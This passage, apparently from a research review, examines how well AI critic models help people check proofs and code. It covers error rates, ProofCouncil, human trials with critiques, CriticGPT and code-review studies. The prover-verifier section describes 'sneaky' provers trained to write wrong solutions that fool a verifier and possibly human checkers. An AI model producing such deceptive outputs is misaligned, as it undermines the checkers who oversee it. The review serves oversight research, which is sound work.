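The experts found a substantive error in 8.7% of the solutions the critic accepted (95% confidence interval 6.3% to 11.5%) and judged 18.1% of those it rejected to be correct (15.3% to 21.1%). Fang and colleagues call these the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. The chance that the critic rejects a correct solution differs from the second rate because it also depends on the share of solutions the critic accepts, which was 42.3%. For every 1,000 solutions, the rates imply roughly the following.

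| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 386 | 104 | 490 |
| Flawed solutions | 37 | 473 | 510 |
| Total | 423 | 577 | 1,000 |

The critic therefore rejected about 93% of flawed solutions and 21% of correct ones. For a checker, the chance that a solution contains an error falls from 51% to about 9% if the critic accepts it and rises to about 82% if the critic rejects it.

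These figures would change if errors were rarer. If only 10% of solutions were flawed and the critic still rejected 93% of those and 21% of the correct ones, only about a third of the solutions it rejected would be flawed, compared with 1% of those it accepted.

The false acceptance rate ranged from 6.8% in mathematical analysis to 11.4% in differential geometry, and the false rejection rate ranged from 15.8% to 20.7% in the same two subjects. The intervals for false acceptances overlap (2.4% to 13.4% in analysis and 5.6% to 19.2% in differential geometry), so the difference in that rate could be due to chance.

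The number of reviews that found no error tells the checker more than the verdict does.

| Reviews finding no error | Share of all solutions | Share the experts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

When only one review objected, the solution was usually correct. These cases account for about half of the critic's false rejections. Accepting solutions with one objection would let through about 53 more correct solutions per 1,000 but also about 25 more flawed ones, and would raise the share of accepted solutions with an error from about 9% to 12%. A checker with little time could start with the 26% of solutions on which the reviews split, because the unanimous verdicts are much more reliable.

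Some of the critic's apparent mistakes may be matters of judgment. Two experts who independently judged 180 of the solutions agreed on 89.4% of verdicts, not much more than the 85.9% agreement between the critic and the experts. But the critic had reference solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems, so its rates may well be worse when it checks a new theorem.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

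A critic can correctly reject a derivation but misidentify the error. Suppose a critic rejects the earlier lines proof but returns only the flag from the second set, which marks step 4 as wrong. It would get full marks on a test that scores only verdicts. But a person who checks step 4 will find it sound, and may then accept the proof without finding the error in step 5.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often this happens. Experts analyzed 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, reading each to the end and separating fatal errors from repairable ones, because the first error is not always the one that invalidates the argument. Kong and colleagues scored the critics' verdicts alone, then scored them again, this time also requiring the explanation and error location to agree with the experts' analysis. The table gives the results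 for four of the models.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Requiring models to give the right reason for rejecting an invalid proof lowered the average score on those proofs by 12.3 percentage points across all the models tested. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof, but it accepted 62% of the invalid ones. The proofs were harder to judge than usual because Kong and colleagues had selected ones on which another model gave different verdicts when it judged the same proof repeatedly.

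A flag at the right location can also give the wrong reason. Barkallah and colleagues could compare the flags in their 100 corrected papers only with error locations, such as "Lemma 5", so a critic that objected to the right lemma on false grounds would still score a hit. Requiring an exact location is also a problem because experts often disagree about it. In Fang and colleagues' study, when both experts rejected a solution, they chose the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time and were within one step 76.9% of the time.

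Vague records of the error make matching even harder. One withdrawal notice in *Beyond Imitation* describes the error only as "a flaw in Lemma 9". An AI review of the withdrawn paper stated that Lemmas 7 and 9 were not convincingly shown to be correct, and singled out an algorithm in Lemma 9. The model that scored the reviews did not count this as an exact match. The notice alone is not detailed enough to determine whether the review found the actual flaw.

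A flag must also convey how serious the error is. On MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues but correctly identified the severity, type and any affected result for only 42.0%. For just 12% of the papers, it found every known issue and described them all correctly.

### ProofCouncil's mistaken critics

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it over many rounds. They entered it in the second batch of First Proof, where expert referees graded its answers. The critic helped stop wrong solutions on most problems, but on two problems it failed in opposite ways.

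On Problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not establish. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, adding information in stages. With the proof alone, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions once it was given a human solution for comparison, and with the referees' reports it agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved. A checker who saw only the first of these responses would have looked near the gap but might not have realized it was fatal.

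On Problem 3, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees judged correct but in need of minor revisions. A checker who trusted the critic would have discarded a good proof or spent time repairing faults that did not matter.

In Problem 10, the critic's history may have affected its judgment. The original critic, which kept its earlier exchanges with the author, accepted seven intermediate versions of the solution. A fresh critic, using the same model without that history, rejected all of them. The referees also found the solution incomplete. Schmitt and colleagues think this suggests that independent re-evaluation can matter, although one problem is not enough to establish whether the history caused the mistakes.

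A fresh start may not help when the critic misunderstands the question. Before the competition, Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on open problems from researchers, who sent back 21 reviews. Two of the answers correctly solved easier versions of the problems. The critic had read these problems the same way the author did, so it was unlikely to notice that the answers solved the wrong versions.

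### Why these tests cannot measure the benefit to people

Whoever scores a flag in these tests already knows where the errors are, but a person checking a new derivation does not, and may dismiss a correct flag or accept a false one. The tests also don't measure how long people take to resolve flags, or whether having a critic changes how carefully they read.

As in the earlier arithmetic, the benefit also depends on how many of the errors a critic finds are ones the checker would have missed. To measure this, researchers have to compare how many errors people catch in derivations with and without the critic.

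## Experiments in which people check mathematics with critiques

The recursive self-critiquing study by Wen and colleagues is the closest to such a comparison in mathematics. Its large gains came when people judged other people's work. When a model wrote the solutions and critiques, adding the critiques gave people only one or two more correct answers out of 64.

### People judging other people's critiques

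Of the 32 graduates who took part, 22 had a background in science or technology. Most had scored about 100 out of 150 in high-school mathematics, and most had worked full-time labeling data. The participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The mathematics questions came from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, and were moderately difficult.

At the response stage, a person solves the question and writes out the reasoning. At the critique stage, a person reads two responses, assesses them in writing and chooses an answer, which may differ from the answers in both responses. At the critique-of-critique stage, a person reads the two responses and two critiques of them, and again chooses an answer. A "critique" in this study is therefore a comparison of two solutions that ends in an answer and need not flag any particular step.

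| Stage | Accuracy | Majority vote with equal effort | Vote over the answers shown | Confidence (1 to 5) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 66.3% | 81.8% | – | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| Critique | 82.5% | 86.6% | 66.4% | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Critique of critique | 90.6% | 90.6% | 81.3% | 4.0 | 15.5 |

The two votes are baselines that use the same number of pieces of work as a critique of critiques, which takes five: two responses, two critiques and the final judgment. One vote uses five responses, and the other uses two responses and three critiques. The critique of critiques scored 4 percentage points higher than the majority vote among three critiques, a difference of two or three questions. That could easily be chance, since the 95% interval around 58 correct answers out of 64 runs from about 81% to 96%.

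The other baseline takes the most common answer among those the person has just read, breaking ties at random. At the last stage its accuracy is 81.3%, well below people's 90.6%, so they did more than side with the majority. A further layer, in which people judged critiques of critiques, raised accuracy to 93.8% at 14.1 minutes a question, compared with 91.2% for a vote with equal effort.

The same people worked at every stage and were randomly assigned to questions. Wen and colleagues do not mention any rule against giving a person the same question twice, so familiarity may explain some of the rise.

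### Adding a model's critiques

In the second experiment, Wen and colleagues used harder questions, the last two multiple-choice problems from each examination. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, wrote solutions, critiques of those solutions and critiques of the critiques. The same participants judged them. This table shows how many of the 64 questions they answered correctly, with their average confidence and time.

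| What people read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 28 correct; 2.2; 23.2 min | 28 correct; 2.2; 23.2 min |
| Two model solutions | 34 correct; 2.6; 22.9 min | 44 correct; 3.4; 25.4 min |
| Solutions and model critiques | 36 correct; 3.2; 23.9 min | 45 correct; 3.6; 21.3 min |
| All of these and critiques of the critiques | 35 correct; 3.1; 16.6 min | 42 correct; 3.5; 22.9 min |

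The counts follow from the published percentages, all of which are exact multiples of 1/64. That fits one human judgment per question.

Reading a model's solutions helped people a great deal, especially with the larger model. The critiques added little, as the difference between the second and third rows is one question with the larger model (68.75% to 70.31%) and two with the smaller one (53.12% to 56.25%). The experiment was far too small to show whether the critiques helped. Treating the two sets of 64 judgments as independent gives a 95% interval for the effect of the larger model's critiques from about 14 points worse to 18 points better.

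The results on the English reading questions in the same study are no clearer. People gave five more correct answers with critiques from the smaller model and two fewer with critiques from the larger one.

The critiques also had mixed effects on time. People took four minutes less per question with the larger model's critiques and one minute more with the smaller model's. These times include writing out reasons, which a checker who only wants a verdict could skip. The nominal limit was 20 minutes per question, but deadlines applied only to whole packages of questions, and most of the average times exceeded 20 minutes.

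The gain may have been small partly because the critiques contained little new information. The larger model's solutions were right 63.3% of the time and its critiques only 61.7%. People who had read just the solutions were already more accurate than either. In a separate test without people, Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions. It reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when only one was right and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

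With the smaller model's critiques, confidence rose more clearly than accuracy, from 2.6 to 3.2 on the five-point scale, with two more correct answers. In the human-only experiment, the step from critique to critique of critique brought about five more correct answers, but confidence rose by only 0.1. The comparison is rough because people started from a much lower level in the harder experiment. Still, a critique that makes people more confident without making them much more accurate could encourage them to defer to wrong advice, as researchers have measured in other settings.

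With the larger model, people answered three fewer questions correctly with the extra layer of critique than with one layer, and two fewer than with no critiques. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that the gains from human critiques continue when a model writes every layer.

The choice of questions also limits the result. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the models always or never answered correctly. On the remaining questions, a model's two solutions often disagree, so the reader can tell that something is wrong. A referee with a single proof has no second solution to compare it with. Leaving out the questions that a model never answers correctly also removed the cases where a person overseeing it most needs help.

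### Showing people the reasoning

Other experiments use no critic and vary how much of a solution people see, or how it looks, to test whether this improves people's judgments of it. The results are relevant to critics because a flag or step label also works by directing attention to part of a derivation.

Seeing a model's reasoning does not always help people judge its answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 university students judged a model's answers to competition-style problems. The set had 40 problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged 16 different problems, eight from the answer alone and eight with the model's reasoning. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper. Accuracy was 83.6% from the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning. The gap is four judgments out of 152 in each condition,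 so the reasoning may have made no difference.

The students had passed a screening test and could probably solve many of the problems themselves. Three language models that judged the same items had more to gain from seeing the reasoning. When they had to reply at once, they were right 55% of the time from the answer alone and 85% of the time with the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification helps most when it gives the reader information they would not otherwise have. The same probably applies to flags, so a critic would be more useful to a checker at the edge of their competence than to one who could easily find the error alone.

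Zhu and colleagues also tested whether rewriting the solutions helped raters catch errors. Changes of style did not help. For mathematics, comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewriting it to show inconsistencies did help. This is close to what a critic does, but the raters in that test were models.

### Interactive displays and highlights

A more readable layout might make errors easier to find even if it adds no information. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 129 undergraduates and analyzed the results of 125. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps to grade-school word problems, in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. With no time limit, the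 students judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

The plain format was ordinary text. The three interactive formats placed a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own color and let the student step through the reasoning. One showed the reasoning as text, another as pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program), and the third as a graph with arrows from each quantity to those calculated from it.

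| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format was significantly better than plain text on both verdicts and error location, but none of the pairwise differences in time was statistically significant. The published result of the overall test is exactly the same (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, error location and time. These are three different sets of data, so at least two of the results are probably mistakes.

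The verdict scores are also hard to interpret because 90% of the solutions were wrong. A student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average in any format. If an interactive display merely made students more suspicious, their scores would rise. The figures for locating the faulty step are better evidence, because students could not identify the step through suspicion alone. However, each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often each format led people to reject correct solutions.

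A second experiment, in *HoT* (2025), found that highlights made people less likely to catch wrong answers, a drawback the first experiment could not have measured. The highlights show facts from the question and mark where the answer uses them. Sixty-three students each judged ten model answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights, in at most two minutes per question. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Students with highlights took an average of 47 seconds, compared with 62 without. They accepted 84% of correct answers, compared with 79% without highlights, but caught only 55% of wrong ones, compared with 72%.

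The highlights seem to have made students more likely to believe an answer, whether or not it was right. Scores varied widely between students, so the small gain on correct answers could be due to chance, though the loss on wrong answers is harder to explain by chance.

On these figures, the highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Many models are more accurate than that on easy questions, so the analysis in *HoT* estimates a net benefit on real datasets. But someone who checks a derivation is mainly trying to find errors, and these students missed 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them.

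A critic that leaves most steps unmarked might have a similar effect if checkers read the missing flags as approval. It might also have the opposite effect, because flags cast doubt on steps, whereas highlights tend to support them. Neither experiment tests this.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

A model can also help the checker indirectly, by shaping how another model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, is then rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct. In its "helpful" role those solutions must be correct, and in its "sneaky" role they must be incorrect. In the next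 round the verifier trains on these new solutions and becomes harder to fool.

To see whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. The checkers made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded the results of the four checkers who did no better than chance. The paper graphs average accuracy and time but doesn't give exact figures.

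Training a prover only to get correct answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people checked them more slowly and less accurately. When the training included the verifier, people's speed and accuracy improved from round to round, and the model's final solutions were about as easy to check as its initial ones. The model also solved many more problems than at the start, though fewer than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost performance a "legibility tax".

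The checkers never saw the verifier's assessment, so this experiment does not measure critic assistance. It does suggest that a critic's usefulness depends on who wrote the derivation. A checker may need less help with a solution written to be easy to check, and the large gap between the two kinds of training shows that the writing alone can matter a lot.

The sneaky solutions are relevant to shared blind spots because, if the errors that fool a small model also fool people, a critic will tend to miss the same errors as its user. In a pilot study, people became less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds. But only ten checkers took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random and limiting each person to four hours, but it did not include the sneaky solutions.

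### Feedback on individual steps

*LeanSide* (2026) is the closest work to step-level critiques. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language and revised them using a system's feedback on each step. The system translates a step into formal mathematics, checks it, and translates the checked version back for the student to read. These students were correcting their own proofs, unlike the participants in the other experiments.

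Some of the help was accidental. The translation sometimes silently corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose (the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns). In 11 recorded revisions, students found their error because the translation differed from what they had written.

In another 11, the feedback was accurate but harder to understand than a human tutor's would have been. The students still made progress, but they needed more time and turned to textbooks and web searches. One had written ‖Q‖, the norm (a measure of size) of a matrix Q, and the system replied that this was not a defined operation. The student was confident that matrices have norms, searched the web, found an AI-generated answer that began "Yes, you can", and read no further. On the next step, the system replied that a matrix cannot equal a single number. The student returned to the search result, saw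 that it referred to particular kinds of norm, and realized that the first objection had been right.

The student had dismissed a correct flag because its explanation was too brief. Enough dismissals like this would cancel a critic's benefit, as in the earlier arithmetic. This flag would still count as a success in tests that match flags to known errors, although it did not by itself persuade the student.

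### The missing trial

None of these experiments combines long derivations, expert checkers and a critic that flags steps. Researchers have compared people with and without a critic on code and summaries, but apparently not on proofs. In a simple trial, experts would all read the same derivations, whose errors the organizers already know, and each expert would get the critic's flags on a randomly chosen subset.

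The 16 First Proof answers that Barkallah and colleagues used, which contain 24 known errors, could supply some of the material. But only three of the answers are correct, too few to measure the harm from false alarms. The organizers would need to add correct proofs, perhaps including repaired versions of the flawed ones. They would also have to keep the share of flawed proofs secret from the checkers, since a checker who expects an error in every proof will read differently from a referee.

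Each expert should read a proof only once, to avoid the familiarity that may have influenced the self-critiquing study. But the same expert can check some proofs with flags and others without, which is useful because mathematicians differ greatly in speed and skill. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes a small study of this kind on a related task, translating proofs into Lean. Participants worked without AI in one week and with it in another, in random order, and the researchers measured accuracy and time. Eight people completed the study, and the analysis covered seven of them, who produced over 80 hours of screen recordings in total.

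Each expert should give a verdict and also report where the error is and why the step fails, because a checker can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Other mathematicians would then grade the reports without knowing which experts had seen flags. The grading could follow *RMA* (2026), in which mathematicians judged AI-written solutions to First Proof problems with the systems' names removed and the order randomized. At least three experts worked on each problem independently, and a verdict of correct or incorrect required all of them to agree.

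The analysis should treat three kinds of passage separately:

- **Errors the critic flags.** The gain here shows how often experts recognize a true flag on an error they would otherwise have missed.
- **Errors the critic misses.** If experts with the critic find fewer of these than experts without it, the critic has caused omission errors.
- **Sound steps with false alarms.** If experts with the critic reject more of these, they are making commission errors. The extra minutes they spend are a cost even if they dismiss every false alarm.

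The critic should produce its flags once, before the trial, so that every expert who gets help with a proof sees the same ones. A third group could receive extra reading time instead of flags, to separate the effect of the flags from the effect of spending longer on the proof. Comparisons between critiques of critiques and single responses had a similar problem, because the critiques drew on more work.

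Such a trial would have to be much larger than the self-critiquing experiment. Suppose experts find 70% of errors alone and 80% with a critic. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about 290 opportunities to find an error. Detecting a gain as small as the one with Qwen2.5-7B, from 53% to 56%, would take about 4,000 per condition, compared with the 64 in that experiment.

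With the First Proof material, 24 experts could each read all 13 flawed proofs, half of them with flags. That would give 288 chances to catch an error in each condition, although errors in the same proof share a reader and so provide somewhat less evidence than independent ones. At two hours per proof, the reading would take 624 hours, not counting the sound proofs. It would also be hard to find 24 people qualified to judge research in so many fields. It would be easier to find readers for proofs at the level of doctoral examinations, but that experiment would not show whether a critic helps with research papers.

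## Experiments with critics on summaries and code

OpenAI ran the two foundational experiments on people working with a critic, one with summaries in 2022 and one with computer code in 2024. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date, but how people used the critics' flags is still informative.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained models to find flaws in short summaries, using critiques that paid labelers had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers read a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and its summary, then listed as many flaws as they could.

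Unassisted labelers wrote critiques from scratch. Assisted labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by its estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The experiment used three kinds of summary: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. No labeler saw the same passage twice.

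Assisted labelers reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted labelers. Most of the flaws they reported came straight from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many flaws from the model as unassisted labelers found, so they wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted labelers did. The model may have already covered the flaws they would have found, or they may have searched less.

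Most of the extra flaws were minor, though labelers also reported more serious ones. An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of critiques.

| Critiques shown | Flaws reported per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The critiques hardly changed the total time, but the time per reported flaw fell from about 8.5 minutes to 4.8.

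Labelers might have reported more flaws with assistance only because they accepted bad critiques. The deliberately misleading summaries help test this because their writers had recorded the hidden flaws. Assisted labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% without assistance. But because assisted labelers reported more flaws, the number of invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. In a proof, each invalid critique would be a false alarm that the checker had accepted.

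A person checking a proof also has to reach a verdict, which this experiment did not require. Saunders and colleagues had first asked people which of two answers was better, using the judgments of five unassisted people as the standard. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the model's critiques improved it only slightly, and that gain could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because it needed far more labeling to show an effect.

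### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors edited the code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as they would in a code review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.

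Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a definite bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse.

CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic trained on proofs with planted sign errors might similarly overlook missing cases.

McAleese and colleagues' main comparison of CriticGPT with people used natural bugs, meaning ones a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons. The published interval of 60.5% to 65.1% has a confidence level of only 69%, and a 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. On planted bugs, which were usually harder to find, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than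 80% of the time. The 63% figure for natural bugs in OpenAI's announcement compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT, not with people.

The people who wrote the competing critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task and could run the code, but they tended to write fewer comments than the models and sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular library. A referee who knows a paper's field well might be harder for a model to outperform.

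### People and critic together

In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's flags and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques left out fewer clear and severe problems than those of people working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of people working alone.

The teams' advantage over the critic seems to have come mainly from filtering, since contractors often deleted flags but less often added any. They behaved much like the checker in the earlier arithmetic who only judges the critic's flags, and whose recall therefore cannot exceed the critic's. They presumably also accepted some of the bugs CriticGPT invented, even though they could run the code.

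All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the tests do not show how often a critic leads people to reject sound work. Some indication comes from a separate experiment on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in such an answer, people who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the flag was false, trivial or at least unconvincing. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% and 6% figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

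### Thoroughness against invented errors

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to include both a real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search that builds critiques one flag at a time. The model has to quote a passage from the code and comment on it. The search samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model rates highest, and repeats the process for four rounds. From the resulting 28 candidate critiques, it selects the one with the highest score:

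score = r + λ × n

Here r is the reward model's rating, n is the number of passages the critique highlights, and λ is a bonus for each highlight. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a rating of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a rating of 0.4. The first scores higher when λ = 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the second does when λ = 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6).

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT at four settings, at which its critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Critiques at higher settings were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. Teams of people and CriticGPT balanced comprehensiveness against spurious claims better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a model on the resulting judgments, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

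OpenAI later chose to favor precision in a code reviewer that it deployed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool. They weigh the expected benefit of a flag against its costs:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

In this formula, p is the probability that the flag is correct, S is the time it saves if it is correct, V is the time needed to verify it, and F is the additional time lost if it is a false alarm. If verification takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and a true flag saves an hour, flags are worth showing when their precision is above 29%. The quiet critic from the earlier arithmetic meets this threshold with a precision of 55%, but the noisy one, at 11%, does not. If a true flag saves ten hours, the threshold falls to about 3%, and both critics meet it. The same critic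 could therefore be too noisy for marking homework but useful for checking the main theorem of a paper.

Users can adjust the reviewer's balance through written instructions. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but a change does not prove that the comment was correct, and the study had no comparison group without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

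### The gap between detecting and explaining

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less damaging critique was chosen. If the model's estimates select better answers than its critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that it does not explain. They call the difference between the two methods' results the discriminator-critique gap.

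On summaries, the estimates did better than the critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. This may be because a model can pick up on clues that do not explain what is wrong. For example, it might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often have flaws. A proof critic could likewise give a low rating to a proof that resembles other bad ones, but the rating would not help a checker find the error.

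Critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, where a program checked them instead of a person. This is possible because a model can suggest an error it is unsure about, and the check adds information by rejecting the suggestion if it is wrong. Tentative suggestions may therefore be useful to a person who can check them quickly. Saunders and colleagues thought it unclear whether the gap would ever close completely, even for logical tasks such as verifying a proof.

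The CriticGPT study found that critics' explanations can also identify bugs that overall judgments miss. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A checker should therefore not dismiss a specific flag just because a model has judged the whole derivation correct.

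Asking for an explanation can also make a model reject more sound work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared asking for only a verdict on code with asking for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. With the benchmark's labels corrected, the model rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 5.9% when asked for all three. But when it correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of its fixes passed the tests. Proofs written in ordinary language have no such tests, so a checker would have to read a repaired proof as carefully as the original.

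### Later experiments with people

Later studies have used different tasks and forms of assistance, with mixed results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted issues, ranging from logic bugs to poor documentation. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review by ChatGPT, and 24 with a complete list of the planted issues, which they were told had been generated automatically.

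| Starting point | Planted issues found | Different lines commented on | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% (median) | 484 | 42 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 371 | 56 |
| Complete list of planted issues | Usually 100% | 407 | 57 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. But they found few beyond those they were given. Tufano and colleagues think that the flags drew developers' attention away from the rest of the code, though ChatGPT may also have found the issues that developers would have found anyway. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit or harm, since the 95% interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them.

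Even the complete list saved no statistically significant amount of time, nor did time differ significantly between the other conditions, because developers still had to understand and check each comment. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after people have finished their own. Developers may not like that arrangement. In a field experiment at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to see the model's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

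Other studies have found large time savings. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave annotators translations in which a model had already marked possible errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in industrial software, a model's explanations cut the average time to validate a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. That study mainly covered memory errors, which have relatively clear patterns.

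The form of assistance matters too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence. Adding its reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve overall accuracy, because people did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong. In a later round, when the participant pool had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest form of assistance reduced accuracy.

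Dividing the work between people and the fact-checker also improved accuracy. When the fact-checker decided the cases it was confident about and a majority vote among several people with evidence decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of questions with two possible answers, in which more elaborate forms of assistance gave people no overall advantage over simply consulting a model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also describes the evidence on such assistance as mixed.

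### What carries over to mathematics

In most of these experiments, people could check a flag without relying on the critic's argument, by comparing a summary or translation with its source or by running a program. Some flags on proofs allow a similar check. For example, anyone can test the overlap flag on the lines proof by trying n = 2, or look up a theorem that a proof may have misquoted. But there is often no such check for an objection that a step does not follow. The CriticGPT teams filtered out false alarms well, but doing so for these objections would probably be slower and less reliable.

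In one experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct by reasoning alone, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. This fits the small gains from model critiques on the Gaokao questions.

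The main problem may have been the critic's recall rather than people's ability to judge flags. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that were hard to recognize, but gave contractors only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search described above, so a stronger critic might do better. Still, the result shows that critiques can fail to improve people's verdicts in one setting even when people prefer similar critiques to human-written ones in another.

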